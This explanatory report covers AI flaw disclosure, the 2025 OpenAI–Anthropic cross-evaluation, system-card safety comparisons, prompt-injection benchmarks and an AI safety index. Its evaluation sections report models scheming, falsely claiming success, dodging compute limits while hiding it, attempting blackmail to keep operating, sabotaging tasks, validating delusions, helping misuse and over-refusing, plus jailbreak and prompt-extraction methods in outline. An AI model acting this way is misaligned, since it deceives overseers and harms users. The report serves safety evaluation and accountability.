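In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues) that AI companies adopt practices from software security. They said that people who find flaws should submit standardised reports, and that developers should run disclosure programmes that also coordinate the response to flaws affecting many models. Developers should also promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. The group also wanted a central body to relay reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on both of the attacks on OpenAI's models, was one of the 34.

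Jailbreak reporting had changed little by August 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement barred them from discussing even flaws the company had already fixed. The agreements also left it unclear whether a researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could tell more than one of those companies.

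When a flaw affects several labs' products, a lab that finds it can warn the others more easily than an independent researcher can. Anthropic briefed its competitors privately in 2024, and its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot scheme for labs to disclose risks to each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since brokered an agreement to share such information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The public cannot see how much labs use these channels, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures on their use.

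Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience in 2024 supports both sides. Screening stopped nearly all the attacks in one test, but the company was still looking for a full solution.

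Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and would require developers to publish their standards for grading severity. They want an independent clearinghouse to later grade reports itself, notify every affected lab and the relevant governments simultaneously, and publish figures on how long each company takes to fix its models. Anthropic has already opened one such channel, which accepts reports of jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that concern cyberattacks. It doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement, and it lets finders tell other vendors. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly brought about a suspension of access to the model within days of its launch, so the company may have been responding more to government pressure than reforming voluntarily.

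*FLARE-AI* (2026) audited 12 reporting systems and found that researchers often do not know where to report a flaw, and that recipients rarely pass reports on. It also introduced a first version of a common reporting channel, a tool that sends one report to several recipients, including the coordination centre CERT/CC. When the tool launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

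In the Comet case, a clearinghouse could have given Perplexity, Fellou and Opera the same timetable. It could also have told other makers of AI browsers about the problem in July, including Brave's own Leo team, which would then have been a recipient as well as a finder. An outside grader could have settled whether LayerX's reports mattered. But the clearinghouse would keep a flaw private for as long as a fix should reasonably take, and nobody knows how long that is for prompt injection. If it waited for a complete fix, the public might never hear of the flaw. Publishing sooner would mainly warn people what not to trust the product with, roughly as Brave's posts did.

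## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, with the other's consent, and both published their findings on 27 August. Brave, by contrast, had tested Perplexity's browser without asking and decided alone when to publish. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise with Anthropic as the first major one of its kind between labs.

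Each lab had written most of its tests with its own models in mind. In the exercise, each lab ran the other's models through scenarios its own staff had designed, which produced scores for both companies' models on the same tests.

### The arrangement

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and published their scores beside those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models and compared them with its own. The two Claude models, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI usually left Claude's reasoning on, but ran some tests with it off.

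OpenAI used Claude through a public API, which lets developers send requests to a model from their own programs. Both labs also relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the models, because these would have interfered with the tests. A filter that blocks a dangerous request, for example, prevents testers from seeing how the model would have responded. The tests therefore measured the models without some of their usual protection, and a ChatGPT user who made the same requests might have had less success.

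The agreement covered only released models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests and before publication, so the results leave it out.

OpenAI had evidently seen Anthropic's findings before 27 August, because it commented on them in its own report that day. It praised the tests on whistleblowing, for instance, and some on what Anthropic called bizarre behaviour. It did not disclose whether it had read a full draft or could ask for changes, or whether Anthropic had seen OpenAI's findings in return. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) noted that the labs published simultaneously. That gives readers less protection if the labs had already exchanged findings, because each could then make its verdict kinder or harsher in response to the other's.

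### Claude in OpenAI's tests

Claude did best at following the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its developer's instructions above a user's when the two conflict. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions and sent messages meant to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models did as well as o3 and o4-mini or slightly better. In one failure, though, Opus 4 recognised the trick and said it would not fall for it, but included the password in its explanation.

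Claude also beat o3 at keeping to its standing instructions when simulated users pushed it, over several messages, to break them. OpenAI expected this because its testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and it then reused them on Claude, which biased the test against OpenAI's own models. Prompts found this way are unusually hard for the model they were developed against, so a different model can score better and still have just as many undiscovered weaknesses.

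The Claude models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini on tests of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 questions on subjects its policies prohibit and disguised each one in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about the past, which o3 resisted better. They resisted some requests in rare languages, apparently because they hadn't understood them.

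In another jailbreak test, the model had to act as a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did very well, as did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI's models also accept a separate developer message, and with one in place, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left these scores out of the comparison because Claude had no similar feature. That was fair to Claude, but the comparison therefore understates how well OpenAI's models resist jailbreaks in products that use the feature.

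The models are harder to rank on hallucination, which means stating falsehoods as fact. OpenAI asked them for facts about real people and for short answers to difficult questions, with web browsing switched off. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. They gave very few false answers about people, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, did best on that test. On the short-answer questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones and differed mainly in how often they answered.

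Whether a cautious model outscores a bold one can depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and get 40 percent of their answers right. The cautious model answers 30 questions, 12 correctly and 18 wrongly. The bold one answers 95, 38 correctly and 57 wrongly. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model scores −6 and the bold one −19. If a wrong answer does half as much harm, the cautious model scores 3 and the bold one 9.5. Each lab could therefore advertise the same results as a win. OpenAI treated a refusal as better than a wrong answer, but thought Claude refused so often that it became less useful. It added that current models find these questions almost trivial with browsing on.

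OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model pursues an aim by deceiving the people it works for. It used 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research, a testing organisation. In one, the model can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. In another, it faces an impossible programming task and may falsely report success. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on schemed most. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though it had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models.

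The written reasoning differed more than the rates did. Before lying, o3 usually wrote plainly that it was going to. Opus 4 tended to avoid words that suggested deception, even while deceiving. In one run, it used a loophole to get round a limit on computing power, then planned an explanation "without directly admitting to config manipulation". A developer monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of trouble would catch o3 more easily. Some models also concluded that they were being tested, and may have behaved better or worse as a result.

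### How a grader's errors change a comparison

An automatic grader rated how harmful each answer to the 60 disguised questions was. OpenAI's researchers checked many of its decisions by hand and concluded that most of Claude's apparent deficit against o3 and o4-mini came from grading errors. The grader tended to make mistakes when a model steered a request towards something harmless instead of flatly refusing, and it made these mistakes more often with Claude.

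In OpenAI's example, a landlord wants to keep out old people, people with disabilities and families with babies, and asks what to tell applicants instead of the real reason. Sonnet 4 explicitly refused, and the grader marked this as a success. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge every applicant by the same financial criteria and to comply with the Fair Housing Act. The grader marked this as a failure, although a landlord who followed that advice would not be discriminating.

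OpenAI's main measure magnified the effect of such mistakes because it covered only the tenth of attempts whose answers were graded most harmful, and a harmless answer wrongly graded as harmful lands in that tenth. Suppose two hypothetical models each face 1,200 attempts and truly fail 30. If the grader marks every answer as either safe or harmful, and the worst tenth comes from all of a model's attempts together, that tenth contains 120 attempts.

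| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 30 | 30 |
| Safe answers that the grader marks as harmful | 6 | 30 |
| Share of all attempts that the grader marks as safe | 97% | 95% |
| Score on the worst 120, with perfect grading | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score on the worst 120, with the grader's errors | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The models are equally safe, but A scores 20 points higher on the published measure because B declines more tactfully. The same errors would have produced a two-point gap if measured over all 1,200 attempts.

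OpenAI disclosed the problem even though this removed most of its own models' lead. If it had left the scores alone, outsiders without the full set of answers would have had little chance of noticing. A competitor could produce a flattering table without falsifying anything if it stopped checking once the numbers looked good.

### OpenAI's models in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic focused more on long, strange conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report, describes how agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated exchanges with each model. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations per model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model had the opportunity and a motive to do harm.

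| Behaviour | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Helping simulated users with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 | Opus 4 resisted, with exceptions; Sonnet 4 about as cautious as o3 |
| Validating a user's delusions | Most often GPT-4.1 | Most often Opus 4 |
| Attempting blackmail to keep operating | All of them | Both |
| Reporting an organisation's large-scale crimes | All, occasionally | Both; Opus 4 slightly more often than any other model |
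| Refusing inappropriately in extreme cases | o3, about 4% | Sonnet 4, under 1% |
| Sabotaging a task unnoticed | Succeeded less often; o4-mini did well for its general ability | Succeeded more often, mainly because of greater general ability |

OpenAI's worst results were on misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. The users were simulated, and the labs had turned off some external safeguards. But when a model complies this easily, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on external filters.

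Every model showed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the most worrying cases, a simulated user described paranoid beliefs, and the model objected at first but later went along with them. Every model also attempted blackmail in scenarios that gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. This shows what the models can do under pressure more than what they are likely to do in an office.

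Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of what it measured. Alignment here means behaving as the developer and the public would want. Anthropic had a commercial motive to suppress this result, and several features of the tests make it more convincing. Claude models summarised and scored much of the output, which could have biased the scores towards Claude. Most tests also used a text-based set-up that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for its API and may have disadvantaged its reasoning models. Some relied on prefilling, where the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply, a feature OpenAI's API does not offer to outside users.

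The same weaknesses make the harsher results a little less certain. If Claude graded answers more leniently when their style resembled its own, o3's lead over Opus 4 was probably larger than it looked, but GPT-4o may have trailed by less. The misuse gap is probably too large to explain this way. Grading the answers again with another company's model could have settled the question.

Overall, Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" that any of the models would carry out high-stakes sabotage or escape control, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

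Both labs published flaws that their own models shared with the competitor's, despite the usual incentive to neglect them. The arrangement may help explain why, since a lab gains little by hiding a shared flaw when the other lab is testing the same models and about to publish. If both had also promised, before seeing any results, to publish them, they could no longer choose to stay silent. But each lab chose its own tests, and a reader can't tell whether either one ran others and left them out.

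### What the labs took from it

OpenAI concluded that reasoning models had generally been the safest in both labs' tests. VentureBeat similarly reported that both companies had found reasoning models such as o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 resistant to jailbreaks. The results fit these claims well for o3 but poorly for o4-mini. In Anthropic's tests, o4-mini was among the models most willing to help with misuse, and in OpenAI's scheming tests it did about as badly as Opus 4. OpenAI acknowledged in its section on scheming that reasoning models had shown no consistent advantage in those tests.

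OpenAI also reported that Anthropic's criticisms mostly matched problems it was already working on. It said GPT-5 was better on misuse, sycophancy and hallucination, partly because of a new training technique. It did not name any change it had made because of Anthropic's tests, but there had been little time to make one, since GPT-5 came out within weeks of the testing. OpenAI valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios because they tested its models in situations its own benchmarks did not prioritise.

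GPT-5's release also weakened the exercise as a public check, because OpenAI could answer each finding with a claim about GPT-5 that Anthropic had not tested. By late August, customers wanted to know about GPT-5, and they had only OpenAI's claims to rely on. Testing by Anthropic before the release would have avoided the problem, but neither lab had given the other access to an unreleased model.

Both companies wanted future tests to be easier to run. OpenAI found the work straightforward but wanted more standardised tools, and thought government testing bodies, such as those in the United States and Britain, could be particularly useful. Anthropic considered alignment testing methods immature and wanted to release its materials so that others could test models without a deal between developers. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations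 for other models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. A tool that anyone can run partly addresses the problem of selective disclosure, because sceptics can repeat the test and look for what the publisher omitted.

### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after the tests but before the companies published the results. It announced the decision on 1 August 2025, after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

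OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, said that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry and served safety. She called Anthropic's decision to revoke access disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Nulty promised that OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

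Anthropic's commercial terms, according to The Decoder, "explicitly prohibit reverse engineering and using the models to develop competing products". The old Network Associates licence forbade customers to publish reviews, whereas these terms restrict what customers may use the product for. An ordinary business can therefore test Claude and write what it likes, but almost all research at another frontier lab contributes in some way to a competing product.

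The safety comparisons show how difficult it is to separate safety evaluation from product development. OpenAI used them to see how its own models behaved under similar conditions, and adjusted those models where needed. If OpenAI gives Claude a thousand prompts about self-harm, finds that Claude handles them better, and retrains its own model to match, it has run a safety evaluation and also used Claude to improve a competing product. Anthropic decides whether to treat this as evaluation or development, and it has the most to lose from an unflattering result.

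Anthropic's promise of continued access did not remove that discretion. A spokesperson made the promise to a journalist, and the company did not clarify whether the block would affect OpenAI's safety testing. The federal law against contractual bans on reviews helped NSS Labs against CrowdStrike, but it would not obviously solve the problem here, because Anthropic could reply that it had objected to product development, not assessment.

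Anthropic had a legitimate concern. A competitor with unlimited access can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, and its requests may look much like those of a large test. But the decision would be easier to trust if the terms defined a safety evaluation, guaranteed access for it and let an outside party settle disputes. As things stood, a lab that published a harsh finding about Claude would depend on Anthropic's goodwill to check whether the flaw had been fixed.

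### The second round that never came

The two labs do not appear to have held another joint round by December 2026. Anthropic lists dozens of research articles published between the August 2025 exercise and July 2026, and none describes one. Anthropic continued to test competitors' models on its own. In October 2025 it published a study that used more than 300,000 queries to compare how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI handle conflicts between values. In July 2026 it described models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A lab can study a released model this way without an agreement as long as the developer keeps selling it access, but it needs one to get relaxed safeguards or a competitor's commitment to examine its products in return.

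In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had almost agreed to resume testing. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, adds that lawyers for both sides had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year. Each lab would have tested the other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. They would have had API access to models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones. Each would also have promised not to keep the other's data, which would have partly addressed the concern about distillation.

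The deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed "for unknown reasons", according to a podcast quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests that the labs' lawyers may have considered that revealing a model's flaws hurts its maker immediately, while everyone shares the gain in safety. Liability is another possible reason. Elon Musk, who had floated a similar proposal, said a lab that released a model after a competitor's warning would face "enormous" liability. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary, because companies that join collect written warnings that those staying out avoid.

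The liability argument is plausible but weaker than it first appears. A lab's own safety team also leaves written warnings, so refusing outside tests doesn't keep warnings out of the lab's files. The proposed contract covered only models already on the market, so a warning would come too late to affect the decision to release a model, though the lab would still have to decide whether to keep selling it. Nobody has explained publicly why the talks failed, so attributing the failure to lawyers' fears is a guess. The 2025 exercise does at least show that two labs could accept the commercial cost once.

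Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Microsoft has invested in both labs, and Ehsan thinks it could profit if regulators made outside testing compulsory. OpenAI was still looking for ways to cooperate. It was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety measures, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). None of this would have extended the abandoned contract to unreleased models, including any that escaped a lab's controls during internal testing.

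## Labs rank their own models against rivals' on safety, 2025 to 2026

Labs can still compare their models with competitors' without an agreement. Labs publish some of these comparisons in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that they release with their models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the card, but an outside firm produced the card's most striking comparison with competitors.

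### Claude against prompt injection

Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI models, tested how well Fable 5.1 and other companies' models resist prompt injection. Its benchmark has 37 scenarios in which a model writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer's graphical interface while an attacker tries to make it do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from the contests, choosing ones that tended to work on many models.

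An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent of the time against the best competitor, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Against most of the others, the success rate was between 24 and 53 percent.

This comparison is one-sided, but good for its kind. Gray Swan developed the benchmark with British and American government testing bodies, and Anthropic discussed several of its weaknesses. For example, models that contestants had attacked directly do worse on it because the attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic left those models out.

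Gray Swan still tested the models under unequal conditions. It tested Claude with Anthropic's standard filters on, which send some risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tested competitors' models as released to the public, and Anthropic apparently did not know what safeguards they had. The filters probably did not decide the result, since attacks succeeded in 0.06 percent of the runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07 percent of those that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

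A more serious limitation is that the attacks are fixed. Real attackers try something else when they fail, and Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed sets can create a false sense of security. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each, and later built a stronger version.

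| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | First Shade: share of attempts that succeeded | Stronger Shade: share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% |
| Best competitor | 9.2% | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |

These figures are for Claude without its dedicated injection detectors, which cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.8 percent. Anthropic considers that attacker to have a large advantage over a real one, because it practised on the same scenarios used in the test. All the attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came after the filters had passed the request to Opus 4.8.

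Opus 5 resists the first version of Shade better than Fable 5.1 does, but it does worse against the second. Since the ranking of two Claude models changed when one firm improved its attacker, the ranking of Claude and Gemini might change too. Readers can't check this from the card, because Anthropic compared only Claude models in the Shade tests.

Gray Swan also found an error in the Shade results it had supplied for earlier cards. Some runs it had labelled as Claude answering without its reasoning step had used reasoning, because a default setting had changed. The results in the September card use the correct settings. A lab testing a competitor's model from outside could easily make the same mistake, and might have nobody to point it out.

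### How often the publisher wins

In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 behaved in a more aligned way than other developers' models. In July 2026, it reported that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company had tested.

| Claude model | Compared with | Measure | Who tested and graded | Did Claude come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Other developers' models | Aligned behaviour | Anthropic | Yes |
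| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Every other model Anthropic tested | Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen 3.8 and others | Resistance to fixed prompt injections | Gray Swan | Yes |

In the 2025 exercise, when OpenAI was testing Claude at the same time, Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 above its own Opus 4 on most measures. Three results from one company are far too few to show that labs' own models come out ahead when they publish alone. The models are also a year newer, and Claude may be safer on these measures. The table has no information on how OpenAI or Google choose their comparisons.

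### Where the competitors are missing

Anthropic included competitors' models in its prompt injection comparison, which Claude won easily. Its tables on malicious coding, malicious computer use, election-related requests and social bias list only Claude models. On malicious computer use, Mythos 5.1 refused 86 percent of harmful tasks and Opus 5 refused 94 percent, but a competitor's model might have done better than either. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for leaving competitors out, since sending another company's model hundreds of requests for malware could break that company's terms.

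A lab can mislead readers with accurate numbers by publishing only the tests its own model wins. Suppose it runs 12 tests on its model and an equally safe rival model, and each test is equally likely to favour either. The lab's model will win about six. If the lab publishes only those, readers will see its model win every test. To notice the omission, they would need a list of the tests the lab had planned before it saw any results.

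Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a nearly finished draft of the card's alignment section and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, then asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but had reservations about what it omitted. The draft did not separately describe two further incidents that outside partners had reported, and its list of the tests' blind spots left out some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed other parties' permission to describe the incidents, and that neither was as concerning as the one it had described.

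Publishing these reservations is better than keeping them private. But Anthropic's own model did the review, and it was told that the company did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information. That could easily include a test that a competitor had won.

### Tests and graders made in-house

Most of the card's findings on alignment come from an automated audit. An AI investigator receives one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. It then writes the developer's instructions, poses as users and often invents the results of the model's actions. It can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A second AI, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the model on several dozen behaviours. Anthropic runs about 4,100 of these sessions for each model and averages the scores.

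Parts of this audit would favour Claude in any comparison with competitors. One measure is how clearly a model violates Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Competitors train their models to follow other rules, so a model could do badly on this measure because its developer made different choices. Anthropic found in its October 2025 study of value conflicts that each model it tested had its own pattern of priorities.

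Other parts of the audit make it harder for Claude. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which a model acted recklessly or destructively while working for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic developed the attacks for a separate browser-use test on Claude Opus 4.7, then tried them on newer models. Like the jailbreak prompts that OpenAI reused in 2025, such attacks work best against the model they were developed on. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the lab used a test to improve its model or to break it. Anthropic says its alignment tests do not reuse prompts or detailed scenarios from Claude's training, except where noted.

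The judge in the September audit was Claude Mythos 5, one of the models under test. It gave itself a worse overall score than it gave Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, so it did not simply prefer its own behaviour. However, it could still have favoured Claude models over a competitor's.

Anthropic tests whether a model grades a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 did so slightly, the first Claude model to do so since Opus 4.7. Mythos 5, the actual judge, did not, which is mildly reassuring. But a judge that hasn't been told who wrote a transcript may still favour a familiar style. Rescoring a sample of the transcripts with another company's model would be an easy way to find out how much this matters.

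### Old versions

Comparisons often use a competitor's previous model. According to Research & Development World, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview came out two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and compared Mythos mainly with an older Claude model, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 did not compare it with Mythos. Neither company was necessarily avoiding the comparison, since GPT-5.5 was not out when Anthropic published, and OpenAI may have had no way to test Mythos Preview because Anthropic had decided against a general release.

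Anthropic takes most of its figures for competitors from their own publications or from public leaderboards. This gives some protection against careless testing of a competitor's model, since the competitor had a strong incentive to test its own model well. But the two companies may have run the test differently, and figures are available only for tests that the competitor has chosen to publish or that somebody else has run.

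Even a careful comparison soon goes out of date. The model that had done so well in September already had a successor by 11 November, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Letting others repeat the test

Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool, automates the same kind of audit. Users who distrust Claude as a judge can substitute another model, and they can write their own scenarios if they think the existing ones favour Claude. Anthropic released a second version in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios, results for more recent models, and better ways to stop a model from realising it is being tested. Without such measures, the model that is best at spotting tests may look like the safest. In March, Anthropic published a way to measure how easily Petri's transcripts can be told apart from real use.

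Nobody outside Anthropic can fully repeat the audit in the system card, because it uses the company's internal code, records of its staff's work with Claude, and a version of Mythos 5 that will help with almost any request. Outsiders can use Petri to check whether the models rank in a similar order, but they can't reproduce the scores.

Outsiders can also compare the labs' reports. For Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers in Norway examined that card alongside four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how transparent and verifiable the reports were but did not test the models. Such reviews could discourage labs from leaving out the conditions of a comparison, since readers can tell when these are missing without access to any model.

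### The race to the top

On 21 October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a wider argument for making the company's safety work visible, in a post defending a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He wrote that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this is much more effective when the company is at the frontier.

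Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. One was to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the delay had lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The list also included supporting California's AI safety law and publishing extensive reports and system cards.

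If the argument is right, a one-sided comparison can be useful even when it is made for commercial reasons. A competitor that sees its model leak private data 30 times as often as Claude has a reason to fix the problem before customers leave. OpenAI adjusted its models after comparisons with Claude in 2025.

But Amodei also gave evidence against a general race to the top. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this as a selling point against the company.

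The difference probably depends on who is harmed. A customer whose assistant obeys a prompt injection loses their own data or money, so they will pay for a model that resists. A strict filter on biology questions protects people who might otherwise be attacked, but it frustrates the biologist whose harmless question it blocks. Comparisons between competitors are therefore likely to raise standards more for dangers to the customer than for dangers to other people, which could be catastrophic.

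Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's complaints. He objected to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its decision to drop a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden important parts of state law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the weaker commitment as necessary flexibility, and took responsibility for the handling of the bill.

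Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had made real sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. He also thought that even the best available company might not be good enough. Murgia (2026) argued in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic had produced a race towards ever more powerful models. That race is hard to separate from Amodei's strategy, which requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, because every advance Anthropic makes gives competitors a reason to hurry.

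### Grades from a non-competitor

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit and sells no models. It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026, and seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. In the overall score, an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
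|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic also came first in this index, which was compiled by people with no reason to promote Claude. The result supports Anthropic's claim to be ahead of its competitors, but the index mostly measures what companies do and disclose. Only a few indicators concern how their models behave. A lab that publishes long system cards will do well on disclosure whether or not its comparisons are fair. The experts put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with external testers. They gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of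 human extinction.

The grades offer a rough test of the race to the top. If one company's visible safety work led its competitors to catch up, their grades should have risen. Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved its grade, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. However, the two gradings were only half a year apart, and the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades even if the companies' conduct hadn't changed.

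The experts' comments are more damaging to Amodei's argument. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when their models became too dangerous, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. On this point, the leading companies were following one another in lowering their standards. Five companies published fuller safety frameworks, but they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, so the law may explain the improvement better than Anthropic's example does.

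The institute also has its own views, as it exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology. One of its indicators is whether a company answered its survey, and the founder of Encode, where Calvin works, was on the panel. None of this gives it a competitor's reason to prefer one lab's model, but a reader who worries less about extreme risks might reasonably weight the six areas differently.

### When a safety claim is false

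A lab that believes a competitor's comparison is false can answer it in public or go to court. In the United States, the federal Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor whose advertising misrepresents either company's product. A specific figure would be the easiest to challenge. Google, for instance, could rerun Gray Swan's attacks on Gemini and try to show that the 9.2 percent figure was wrong or that unequal conditions made it misleading.

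A statement that one model is "more aligned" than another is harder to attack, because there is no agreed way to measure alignment and the publisher can call it an opinion. Claims about overall risk leave even more room for judgement. In his review of the November card, Mowshowitz described Anthropic's sorting of models into risk categories as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thought most of the resulting decisions were good. A court might also have to decide whether a system card that runs to more than 200 pages and describes its methods at length counts as advertising. And a lab that sued would invite the same scrutiny of its own safety claims.

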